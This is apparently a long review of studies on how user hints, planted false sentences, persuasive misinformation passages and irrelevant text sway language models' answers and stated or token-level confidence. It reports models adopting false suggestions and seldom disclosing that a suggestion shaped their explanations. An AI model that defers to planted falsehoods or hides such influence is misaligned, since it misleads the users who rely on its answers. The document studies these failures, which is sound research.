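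The type of task mattered far more than the stated certainty. In question answering, true suggestions raised Mixtral's accuracy from 55.0% to 85.1%, which is 67% of the possible gain, while false suggestions removed only 12% of its accuracy. In forecasting, Mixtral followed true and false suggestions about equally, as true ones produced 68% of the possible gain and false ones removed 67% of its accuracy. The difference between tasks was smaller for LLaMA. True suggestions produced 48% of its possible gain in question answering and 82% in forecasting, while false ones removed 28% and 73% of its accuracy.

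Sicilia and colleagues suspect that forecasting is more vulnerable because its answers are partly random. The model can't determine how a conversation ends from half of it, so it has little basis for contradicting the user. The number of options may also contribute, since a suggestion drawn at random from up to nine wrong answers usually seems less likely to be right than the only alternative in a two-way forecast.

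The models rarely disclosed the influence. Six graduate students each read 20 of Qwen2's explanations from a negotiation task. Half the cases included a false suggestion, which the readers couldn't see. Only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned relying on a user's suggestion. Even if all of those came from cases with a suggestion, they would make up only about 3% of the explanations for such cases.

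### When the model judges the hedged claim itself

Hedging can also make a model more likely to accept a falsehood. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 211 false statements about climate change from a fact-checking dataset. They asked three models to classify each statement as true or false, and for each model kept only those it labelled false: 181 for GPT-4o-mini, 136 for LLaMA 3 8B and 110 for DeepSeek-V2. They then reworded each statement to express uncertainty in six ways and asked again, five times per statement, taking the majority answer.

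About a quarter of the reworded statements no longer received the label "false". The percentages below follow from the counts in the paper.

| Rewording | GPT-4o-mini | LLaMA 3 8B | DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility ("may") | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Probability ("could") | 27% | 25% | 33% |
| Condition ("if ... then") | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Belief ("it is believed") | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| Question | 16% | 15% | 16% |
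| Vague source | 20% | 18% | 24% |

Only the wordings that expressed belief differed significantly from the others. Attributing a false claim to an unnamed authority moved the model no more than stating it with "may". This is evidence against the idea that mentioning any source makes a statement more credible to a model.

Part of the belief effect may come from the model reading the sentence correctly. As van de Sande and colleagues point out, "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true, since it concerns what people believe. They take no position on how a hedged falsehood should be labeled. But this explanation may be incomplete, because a vague attribution can also turn a claim about the climate into a claim about what somebody says, and it changed fewer than half as many labels as the belief phrasing did.

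The design also exaggerates the effect of uncertainty to an unknown extent. The team kept only statements that the model had labelled false, so labels could change only from "false" to "not false". The team did not include a neutral paraphrase to show how many labels would have changed under a rewording that added no doubt. They also counted responses that were neither true nor false, such as a repetition of the question, as "not false".

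In another exploratory analysis, the researchers asked each model to estimate, from 1 to 100, how often people make statements of each type. All three models were less likely to label a statement "false" when they gave its type a higher estimate. The estimate explained very little of the variation for LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V2, so familiarity is at most a minor part of the explanation. Still, some hedges may work because they make a claim resemble things people often say, and not because the model accounts for the uncertainty.

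These results are compatible with those of Sicilia and colleagues. A user who says "I am about 20% sure" gives the model a reason to discount the suggestion when it has its own answer. A fact-checker instead has to decide whether a claim is false, and hedging makes the claim harder to refute. Neither result shows whether the model's confidence moved in proportion to the hedge.

### Appeals to credibility, and who seems to be speaking

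A longer text can support a wrong answer with an argument or a source, which a one-line suggestion cannot do. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, used FARM, a dataset of persuasive misinformation that Xu and colleagues released in 2024. Each of its multiple-choice questions comes with paragraphs that defend one wrong option through logic, credibility or emotion. One of the logical paragraphs argues that Virginia was the first US state because English settlers founded Jamestown there in 1607. (The right answer is Delaware.)

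The researchers first found the questions that each model answered correctly without any document. They then added one paragraph of misinformation to those questions and measured how often the model adopted it. The table averages this rate over three question sets, with the question, options and paragraph in a single user message.

| Model | Logical | Credibility | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 57.6% | 49.6% |
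| GPT-4o mini | 69.9% | 78.2% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.4% | 65.6% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1% | 74.2% | 61.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.1% | 63.8% | 48.0% |

Credibility appeals had the highest average for all six models, ahead of logical ones by 2 to 9 points. This suggests that citing authority helps a false claim, and it is better evidence than the tiny differences between the hint groups on StrategyQA. The ranking does not hold for every set of models and prompts, however. Xu and colleagues had found logical misinformation the most persuasive, which is why Han and colleagues chose it for their main experiments. The ranking also varied by question set. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, credibility appeals were the least effective of the three, at 45.1%.

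The table cannot isolate the effect of citing a source, because the three versions are different texts. The Virginia paragraph, for instance, belongs to the logical type but begins by citing "historical archives". A better test would keep the argument fixed and change only the attribution. The instructions also inflate the overall adoption rates by telling the model to choose the correct answer "based on the document". A model that adopts the paragraph's answer is partly following instructions, so a high adoption rate does not mean that it would give the same answer unprompted in ordinary conversation.

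Han and colleagues also varied who seemed to be speaking, which had larger effects. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as coming from the user or from the model itself (the assistant), and the same paragraphs can appear in either. LLaMA 3 8B adopted 74.2% of the planted answers on average when credibility appeals appeared in a separate user turn, but only 37.5% when they appeared in an assistant turn. For GPT-4o with logical appeals, the rates were 61.8% and 45.0%. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception, with slightly higher rates for the assistant turn.

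Layout also affected the results. Moving the paragraph out of the question and into its own user turn raised the adoption of logical misinformation by 5 to 8 points for most models, and by 22 for Mistral 7B, even though the paragraph made the same claim just as firmly. For several models, this effect was at least as large as the gap between credibility and logic.

The preference for the user's turn appears to come from instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. Han and colleagues repeated the test on the untuned versions of the four open models, and all four were most susceptible when the text came in the assistant's turn. For LLaMA 3 8B and credibility appeals, average susceptibility was 72.7% in the assistant's turn and 59.5% in a separate user turn, the reverse of the tuned model's pattern. After tuning, three of the four models became more susceptible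 to text in the user's turn. A speaker's influence on a model therefore depends partly on training, and it can change even when the model's information about the question stays the same.

Adding a second and third paragraph of misinformation for the same wrong answer made models adopt that answer more often in some cases but not in others. In most models, the difference between placing the misinformation in the user's turn and in the assistant's turn shrank as the text grew longer, and Han and colleagues could not explain why.

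### True statements that point to a wrong answer

A hint can mislead even when it is true, makes no claim of certainty and names no authority. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 questions about Iran, written in Farsi and English, with a true statement that points towards a wrong option. One question asks which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the hint describes his marriage to a German student in 1931, which was his second. The hint doesn't identify Germany as the answer, and the prompt introduces the hint only as "a piece of information".

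When the hint was added, the nine models' average accuracy on the English questions fell from 48.3% to 22.8%, and the rate at which they chose the hinted option rose from 22.7% to 67.1%. The Farsi averages were similar, although GPT-4o's figures for Farsi prompts without a hint are probably a misprint, because they are identical to its figures for English prompts with one. The table gives the English results, in percent, for five of the models.

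| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, hinted | Hinted option, clean | Hinted option, hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 58.3 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 44.0 | 18.0 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 26.4 | 20.7 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 21.1 | 77.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |

These questions were difficult and covered details that the models often hadn't learned. The hints were unusually good distractors, and the annotators replaced any that were too vague. For a question about which province grows the most saffron, they replaced a remark about South Khorasan's size and population with the fact that saffron originated in a county there. A specific fact probably misleads more than a vague one, but the study did not compare the two.

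A hint could change a model's answer even when the model did not label the hint true. In a separate test, Shafiei and colleagues showed the models each hint alone and asked whether it was true, false or uncertain. All the hints were true, but on average the models labelled 45.1% of the English ones true and 42.3% uncertain. Mistral Small labelled just 11.4% true, yet the same hints raised its choice of the misleading option from 23.3% to 68.6%.

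The models changed their answers more often when they had doubted the hint. In English, adding the hint changed the answer in 37.6% of cases where the model had called it true, 43.6% where it had called it false and 50.4% where it was uncertain. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a model's judgement of a claim controlled the claim's influence. It may be because knowledge of the topic affects both how the model judges the hint and how it answers the question. A model that knows about Jamalzadeh's marriages can recognise that the hint about his German wife is true and also remember that his first wife was Swiss. A model that knows neither fact will be unsure about the hint and will have no firm answer of its own, so the hint can change its answer more easily.

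If that is right, a claim's influence depends heavily on how much information the model has about the question, regardless of how it assesses the claim. This would also explain why the users' stated percentages had so little effect in the study by Sicilia and colleagues. A model with no competing information may adopt the suggested answer whether the user states 20% or 80% certainty.

### Questions that a model can work out

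Claims had much less influence on a task with exact rules. In *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026), six models decided whether a given version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement. In Cargo, Rust's package manager, the requirement ">1" means "version 2.0.0 or later", so version 1.0.5 does not qualify, but models tend to say that it does. Existing software can compute the correct true-or-false answer to every question. The models, tested in June 2026, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, and their accuracy without hints ranged from 80% to 91%.

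Chen and Liu then added hints in the mild form "I think the answer is". Correct hints fixed most of the questions that a model had got wrong, but the models resisted incorrect ones. The researchers argue that this is not indiscriminate sycophancy, since a model that simply agreed with the user would follow both. They think the models often know the relevant rule but fail to apply it until prompted. Adding the rule to the prompt also corrected most errors, but telling the models to break the problem into intervals did not help. Chen and Liu acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate reminding a model of a rule from supplying one that it lacked.

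The asymmetry could also arise if the models were less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 when it is right and 0.55 when it is wrong. With two options, a false hint must multiply the odds of the other answer by more than 19 to overturn a right answer, but a true hint only has to multiply them by more than 1.2 to correct a wrong one. Mild hints of equal strength would then correct many errors and cause very few, even if they didn't make the model recall a rule. However, some errors were highly systematic. GPT-5.1 got all 26 questions wrong that required padding a version number with zeros to fill in missing digits, and a model so consistently wrong may not have been close to even odds. Measuring its confidence in those answers before and after the hint would help decide between the two explanations.

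GPT-4o took part in three of the tests, so the choice of models doesn't explain why SemVerBench's results differ from the earlier ones. GPT-4o adopted 50% to 58% of the planted answers in FARM and lost 23% of its accuracy in TruthTrap, but was among the models that resisted weak false hints in SemVerBench. FARM and TruthTrap required models to choose an option without explaining it, while SemVerBench required only that the response end with a verdict, so a model could work through the rule first. Room to reason can't be the whole explanation, because Sicilia and colleagues also allowed brief reasoning in forecasting and recorded their study's largest accuracy losses there. To resist a false hint, a model may need both a chance to check it and a question that reasoning can settle.

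Results for LLaMA 3.1 8B allow a rough comparison between tone and content. A false suggestion marked "80% sure" cut the model's question-answering accuracy by 31%. The true but misleading facts in TruthTrap cut it by 57%, and the credibility paragraphs in FARM changed 77% of its right answers. These numbers aren't precisely comparable because the questions and instructions differed. But lowering the stated certainty from 80% to 20% recovered only 2.5 points of accuracy, so adding content that seems to support an answer probably matters more than making the speaker sound surer.

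Of these six studies, only Xiong and colleagues' directly compares firm claims with cited sources, and it makes that comparison on only one model, from 2023. SemVerBench tested the newest models, but only with mild hints that cited no source. Those models resisted "I think the answer is" on checkable questions, but they may respond differently to "The textbook shows" on questions they can't work out.

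## How sure is a model of a false answer it took from the prompt?

A false answer that a model adopts from the prompt does less harm if the model gives it low confidence, because a user who checks low-confidence answers will probably catch it. Adoption rates don't measure confidence, but the few studies that also recorded it suggest that it depends on how much false text the prompt contains. After a single false sentence, the token probabilities often still show some uncertainty, but repeating the sentence or supplying a longer misleading passage can remove it.

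### One false sentence, repeated up to ten times

In an early study of this question, *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) asked four models 1,000 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly, from 428 for LLaMA 2 13B to 790 for GPT-4o. They then put a false sentence before each question. For example, they told the model that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* before asking who directed it. Other prompts contained the false sentence two, five or ten times. Control prompts instead had an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the development of video recorders.

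The researchers recorded the average token probability of each answer and two related measures of uncertainty. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t)\right)$$

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible tokens at each position. Fastowski and Kasneci used the ten most likely tokens and averaged over positions:

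$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_{t,i}\log p_{t,i}$$

Both measures rise as the model becomes less certain. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on the questions it originally answered correctly.

| Text before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 95.8 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 73.4 |
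| False sentence, once | 92.1 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| False sentence, twice | 75.9 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| False sentence, five times | 71.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| False sentence, ten times | 68.7 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

One false sentence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, and the irrelevant sentence caused a drop nearly half as large. A second copy of the false sentence lowered accuracy by another 16 percentage points, and the next eight copies together lowered it by only 7 more. LLaMA 2 lost most of its accuracy with the first copy. Its accuracy was 82.9% without any added text, which shows that some of its original right answers were unstable.

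When the models still answered correctly, their confidence barely changed. Average token probability stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 for all four models, whether the prompt had no added sentence, one false sentence or one irrelevant sentence. For wrong answers, a single false sentence raised uncertainty by up to 56.6%. As the false sentence was repeated more times, uncertainty about wrong answers fell in all four models, to as much as 52.8% below its level with no added sentence.

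A model's uncertainty can rise and then fall as the prompt repeats a false answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and the planted answer 0.05, and both answers are one token long. The first false sentence multiplies the odds of the planted answer by 25, which raises its probability to about 0.57 and leaves the model almost evenly split. The second copy multiplies the odds by another 10, which raises the probability to about 0.93.

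| Copies of the false sentence | Model's answer | Probability | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right answer | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 1 | Planted answer | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.76 |
| 2 | Planted answer | 0.93 | 0.26 | 1.08 |

After one copy of the false answer is added to the prompt, the false and right answers are nearly tied, so the model's high uncertainty is a clear sign that its answer may be wrong. After two copies, the false answer has almost as much probability as the right answer had before any were added. The model's uncertainty is then low, which shows only that one answer is far more probable than the others.

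The real averages also depend on which questions they cover, and those change at each step. GPT-4o got about 62 of its 790 questions wrong after one false sentence and about 247 after ten, so most of the errors after ten were new. The newly added questions may have had clearer answers. Measuring how repetition changes confidence in a particular error would require following the same questions from one copy of the false sentence to ten.

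Averaging probabilities over tokens can also hide uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "Alfred" a probability of 0.55 and then gives "Hitchcock" 0.99, because that surname follows "Alfred" in the prompt. The average is 0.77, even though the model was close to naming someone else. For long names, the probability of the first distinctive token would be a better measure of uncertainty.

The irrelevant sentence produced the highest uncertainty overall, but it reduced accuracy much less than the false one. Mistral got 86.6% of its questions right after an irrelevant sentence and 51.6% after a false one. A monitor for unusually high uncertainty would therefore be more likely to flag the less harmful prompt. Fastowski and Kasneci conclude that uncertainty is not a suitable way to detect attempts to mislead a model.

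They also tested whether the models were just going along with the prompt, by asking for the "true and exact" answer instead of the "exact" one. After ten false sentences, the new wording raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.7% to 81.0% and GPT-3.5's from 57.8% to 67.1%, but LLaMA 2's only from 15.8% to 17.7%. The new wording gives no information about who directed the film, so some of GPT-4o's errors probably came from treating the false sentence as a premise the user wanted it to accept. Its confidence in those errors may have partly reflected how it read the task, rather than what it would have said if asked for the facts.

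The accuracy figures do not show how many of the wrong answers repeat the false sentence. Fastowski and Kasneci think most of them do, which is plausible because the false sentence lowered accuracy much more than the irrelevant one did.

### A passage written to mislead

A made-up passage can give a model more reason to accept a wrong answer than a single sentence can. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared three settings: no context, a passage supporting the right answer, and a passage GPT-4.1 mini wrote to support a plausible wrong one. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which provides supporting passages, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. The models were Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Fanar 9B, which was built mainly for Arabic.

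Each model answered each question 15 times in each setting. The models answered many questions correctly on nearly every attempt when given a correct passage, and many incorrectly on nearly every attempt when given a misleading one. Without a passage, the share of right answers per question was more spread out.

To measure uncertainty, the team used the logits, which are the raw scores that a model gives to possible tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For the $K$ tokens with the highest scores $a_1, \dots, a_K$, the measure is

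$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

Higher scores mean lower uncertainty. The team compared these scores on questions where the passage had changed the model's usual answer. When a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, uncertainty fell. When a misleading passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, uncertainty also fell clearly for Gemma and Qwen, most of all for Gemma, although one would hope for it to rise. The change for Fanar was smaller.

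Both kinds of passage therefore moved uncertainty in the same direction. The measure seems to respond to the presence of an answer in the prompt, whether or not that answer is true. In the team's opening example, Qwen answered "Joe Biden" when asked who the US president was. When the prompt said that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, Qwen named Oliver Trump, with higher scores than it had given "Joe Biden".

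This is strong evidence that the models' errors could receive low uncertainty on this measure, but weaker evidence about token probability. Suppose the three highest scores are 20, 19 and 18 in one case and 40, 39 and 38 in another. If these are the only options, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in both cases, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But the uncertainty measure falls from 0.050 to 0.025. The comparison also used only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each answer, so it could miss doubt at the point where the model chose between two names.

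Fastowski and Kasneci found that one false sentence raised uncertainty, which may appear to conflict with these results. A passage may have a different effect because it can repeat a name, add details that fit it and leave out any reason to doubt it. In the simple calculation above, that would be like going directly from no copies of the sentence to two or more. The studies also used different measures, which could explain some of the difference.

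### Why repeated answers can agree on the planted answer

Sampling more answers does not correct for a misleading hint if every sample comes from the same hinted prompt. Suppose a user writes "I think Hitchcock directed it", and an application samples five answers and uses their agreement to estimate the model's confidence. The false claim is in the prompt for all five, so agreement estimates the probability of an answer given both the question and the hint, $P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{hint})$. Collecting more answers only makes that estimate more precise.

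If the model adopts the planted answer 90% of the time, the chance that all five answers repeat it is

$$0.9^5 = 0.59$$

There is another 33% chance that exactly four of them do, so the planted answer would have a confidence of at least 0.8 in 92% of cases. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time on a clean prompt would produce the same scores, so a user who saw only the scores could not tell the two situations apart.

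Real adoption rates vary between questions, which makes unanimous errors more common. If the model always adopts the planted answer on half of the questions and adopts it 80% of the time on the rest, its average rate is still 90%, but the chance of five identical wrong answers rises to (1 + 0.8⁵) / 2, or 0.66.

The outcome is very different if each prompt contains a different wrong answer, such as Hitchcock in one, Spielberg in another and Ridley Scott in a third. The table assumes that in both designs the model adopts the planted answer 90% of the time and otherwise gives its clean answer.

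| Outcome for five answers | Same hint every time | Different hint every time |
|---|---|---|
| All five give the same wrong answer | 59% | 0% |
| No answer appears more than once | 0% | 92% |
| Average share of the most common answer | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The model is equally easy to mislead in both designs, but its answers disagree only when the hints vary. Induced consistency, which scores an answer by how well it holds up under several hints, uses this disagreement. But a question with four options has only three wrong answers, so at least two of five misleading hints must name the same one. On a yes-or-no question, every misleading hint names the same answer.

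Measured confidence also depends on which answer the researcher scores. If all five hinted answers are "Hitchcock", the confidence in "Hitchcock" is 1, but the confidence in the clean answer, "Kubrick", is 0. Induced consistency scores the clean answer, so it can detect a change even when the hint stays the same. An application that receives the question with the user's claim already in it must also ask the model the question without the claim to get a clean answer for comparison.

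If a model's answer changes with the hint, it depends on the prompt, but the answer the model gave without a hint may still be correct. In the example, the model would answer "Kubrick" on only 10% of the hinted prompts even if that were the right answer.

### Full agreement before the hint

A model can switch to a false answer from the prompt even if it always answers the question correctly without the hint. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, on 995 factual questions selected because the model had answered them correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. When the prompt included a made-up conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but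 it switched to Jacob Palis after the other agents gave that name.

A model that gives the same answer 30 times out of 30 gets a confidence score of 1, but this score can't reliably separate answers that are likely to survive a strong hint from those that aren't. A model that gives an answer with probability 0.95 has a 21% chance of repeating it 30 times in a row, while a model at 0.999 has a 97% chance. The odds in favour of the answer are 19 to 1 in the first case and 999 to 1 in the second, so a hint that multiplies the odds of another answer by 50 would change the model's preferred answer only in the first case.

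Xu and colleagues therefore looked for additional information in what a model knows about related facts. They call their measure neighbor-consistency belief. If the right answer is Stanley Kubrick, the related questions might ask whether Kubrick directed *Dr. Strangelove* or which of four directors made *Barry Lyndon*. If $\hat{p}_0$ is the share of right answers to the main question and $\hat{p}_1, \dots, \hat{p}_m$ are the shares for $m$ related questions, the score is

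$$S = \hat{p}_0\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Suppose a model always gets the main question right and gets four related questions right 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Its ordinary agreement on the main question is 1, but its neighbor score is 0.55. The reasoning behind the neighbor score is that a model with only an isolated fact will have less knowledge to weigh against a false claim than one that knows the subject well.

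The team built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each. They took the facts that a model answered with full agreement and compared the 35% with the highest neighbor scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table gives percent accuracy after they added misleading messages from other agents or misleading material from a cited source.

| Model | Agents, low score | Agents, high score | Source, low score | Source, high score |
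|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.0 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8 | 82.4 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 77.3 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 88.2 |

In every comparison, the models kept more of their accuracy on high-scoring facts, by 8 to 12 percentage points. The neighbor score therefore contains information that agreement on the main question does not. But a high score is far from a guarantee, since the models still lost 11% to 19% of their accuracy on those facts. These accuracy figures exclude refusals, and the Thinking model refused more often on low-scoring facts.

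The neighbor score may work partly because it identifies well-known facts. When another model rated the questions' popularity from 1 to 10, the median was about 7 for the high-scoring group and 4 for the low-scoring group. The low-scoring questions were also harder. A simple popularity rating might predict resistance almost as well, and it would take much less compute than asking eight extra questions with ten answers each. Calculating the neighbor score also requires the right answers to the main and related questions, so a user who doesn't know the answer can't use it as a confidence score.

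The 33.8% is not necessarily typical of these models. In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B was right on 62% of low-scoring and 81% of high-scoring facts when all the other agents gave the wrong answer. A single agent that gave the right answer improved accuracy markedly, even when five others gave the wrong one. How far accuracy falls evidently depends on the questions and how the conversation is set up, but in both experiments it fell even on questions where all the answers to the clean prompt had agreed.

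### Stated confidence moves for other reasons

A model's stated confidence could in principle indicate that it took an answer from the prompt when its token probabilities do not. This would require the stated number to reflect something reliable about the answer, but the number often changes with unrelated text.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that remarks before a question can raise a model's stated confidence. It also measured how the remarks affect the relationship between stated confidence and token probability. The remarks included "Your last answer was perfect", a claim that earlier responses were totally wrong, and a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The table gives averages for three small open models on eight tasks. Stated confidence runs from 0 to 10, and the correlation shows how closely it follows token probability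 across questions.

| Remark before the question | Stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Criticism and approval both raised stated confidence, so the models were not simply accepting the user's opinion of them. The increases were small, at most 0.38 on the ten-point scale. The loss of correlation matters more, because the correlation was already weak. Even at 0.27, a linear relationship between the two measures accounts for only about 7% of the variation in stated confidence, and at 0.13 it accounts for less than 2%. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer did not significantly improve the match.

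None of these remarks names an answer, so the results do not show how confident a model would be in a planted one.

A longer prompt can change a model's stated confidence even when its reasoning is the same. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, had Qwen3-32B work through 500 mathematics problems. They removed the last 64 tokens of each piece of reasoning and inserted a request for the model to rate its confidence in one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then kept the reasoning fixed and added text before the problem, either passages from Shakespeare or an earlier exchange about another problem.

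The table shows how often the model chose "Almost certain". Each row is a condition under which the model wrote the reasoning, and each column is a condition under which it rated the reasoning.

| Reasoning written with | Rated with no added text | Rated with 128 tokens | Rated with 16,000 tokens | Rated after another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
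| Long Shakespeare text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |

Since the reasoning in each row is fixed, the extra confidence cannot come from a better solution. The irrelevant Shakespeare text also made the model write reasoning that was about 30% shorter on average and contained less checking. With no added text in the prompt, the model rated this shorter reasoning lower. With the Shakespeare text still there, it gave the shorter reasoning the top rating 85.4% of the time, more often than it gave that rating to the fuller reasoning in the clean prompt.

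Another test supports this explanation. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning that was almost finished and let the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added. The share of continuations that contained "Wait", which often begins a check, fell from 11% to 5%.

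The model's average confidence rose only slightly. It mostly chose between the top two categories, which cover probabilities of 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. If we use the midpoints, the increase from 62.0% to 90.4% in the share of answers in the top category raises average confidence by only about three percentage points. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model usually chose 98 or 99, and the average rose by less than a tenth of a point. But an application that accepted only "Almost certain" answers would accept many more of them after the irrelevant text, even though the reasoning had not improved.

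These experiments are a reason to be careful when interpreting a model's stated confidence after a misleading passage. The passage adds length as well as a false claim, and length alone can raise stated confidence. An irrelevant passage of the same length would be a better control than a prompt with no added passage.

### Which measure gives the best warning?

Consistency-based confidence shows most clearly that a model took its answer from a hint when the hints differ between prompts, or when some prompts contain no hint, because the model's answers then disagree. It doesn't show this when every prompt contains the same hint.

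For a single hinted prompt, the evidence best supports token probability as a warning of a false answer, but only when the false claim is brief. Fastowski and Kasneci found that uncertainty in wrong answers increased after one false sentence, but this warning weakened as they repeated the sentence. Zhou, Medina and Chawla found no useful warning after a misleading passage. Stated confidence is the hardest measure to judge, because the experiments on attitude and irrelevant text planted no answers. They show that stated confidence can change when answer quality does not, but not how it compares with the other measures when a model adopts a false answer.

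There is little direct evidence for this ranking, because none of these five studies measured stated confidence, agreement and token probability on the same planted answers. The case for varied hints comes mainly from the calculation above. The induced-consistency experiments tested whether such hints could identify errors in clean answers, not whether they could expose false answers taken from the prompt. Most of the models were also small or old. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the strongest model in the repeated-sentence experiment, and it was much harder to mislead than LLaMA 2.

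A direct test would give a model the same questions with and without a false claim, record all three measures each time, and distinguish between answers the model adopted from the claim and answers it kept. An AUROC for each measure would show how often an adopted answer had lower confidence than a right answer the model kept despite the same hint. The test would also need a version with an irrelevant sentence, since Fastowski and Kasneci found the greatest uncertainty in that condition.

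## How far should a hint move a rational answerer?

A model may be right to lose confidence after a hint. If a user who is usually right about astronomy says the answer is C, that is evidence for C, and a rational answerer should take it into account. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, raise this objection to studies that treat any shift towards the user as sycophancy. We need to know how large a shift should have been before we can call it too large.

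### The benchmark from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the right shift when we know how reliable the adviser is. For two possible answers A and B and a hint $h$, it says that

$$\frac{P(A \mid h)}{P(B \mid h)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(h \mid A)}{P(h \mid B)}$$

The odds after the hint (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the adviser would give this hint if A were right, divided by the probability that they would give it if B were right.

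Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.75 on a two-option question, so its prior odds are 3 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says B. The adviser would say B 30% of the time if A were right and 70% of the time if B were right. The likelihood ratio is 3/7, the posterior odds are 9 to 7, and confidence in A should fall to 0.56. If the adviser says A instead, the ratio is 7/3, the odds become 7 to 1, and confidence should rise to 0.875. In both cases the model should still answer A. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's initial confidence.

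An adviser who is right 50% of the time on such questions is equally likely to say B whichever answer is right. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the advice should not change the answerer's confidence.

Researchers often measure shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because multiplying the odds by a fixed ratio adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. In the example, agreeing and opposing advice move the log-odds by 0.85 in opposite directions, but opposing advice lowers the probability by 19 percentage points while agreeing advice raises it by only 12.5. The gap widens when the model is surer: with a prior of 0.90 and an adviser who is right 80% of the time, the probability falls by 21 points or rises by 7. A model that reacts more to disagreement than to agreement may therefore be rational.

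The calculation assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's. If both learned from the same data, they may make the same mistakes. In the example, independence implies that both are right on 52.5% of questions. If they were both right on 60% instead, disagreement should lower the model's confidence only to 0.60, and agreement should raise it only to 0.80.

### An adviser with a stated accuracy

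Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this benchmark in a two-turn experiment. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then saw another language model's answer and that model's reported accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten, and gave a final answer.

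The researchers made up the adviser. Its answer agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it, or was replaced with "xx" to give no advice. The researchers also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced that with "xx". The model answered every question once in each of the 36 combinations of six accuracies, three kinds of advice and two displays.

The main results come from 2,000 questions put to Gemma 3 12B. The team also tested Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek 7B on 500 questions per condition, and OpenAI's o1-preview on 150. They gave GPT-4o and o1-preview harder questions, with the two latitudes closer together, to keep their accuracy near 75%. Later experiments used four-option versions of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

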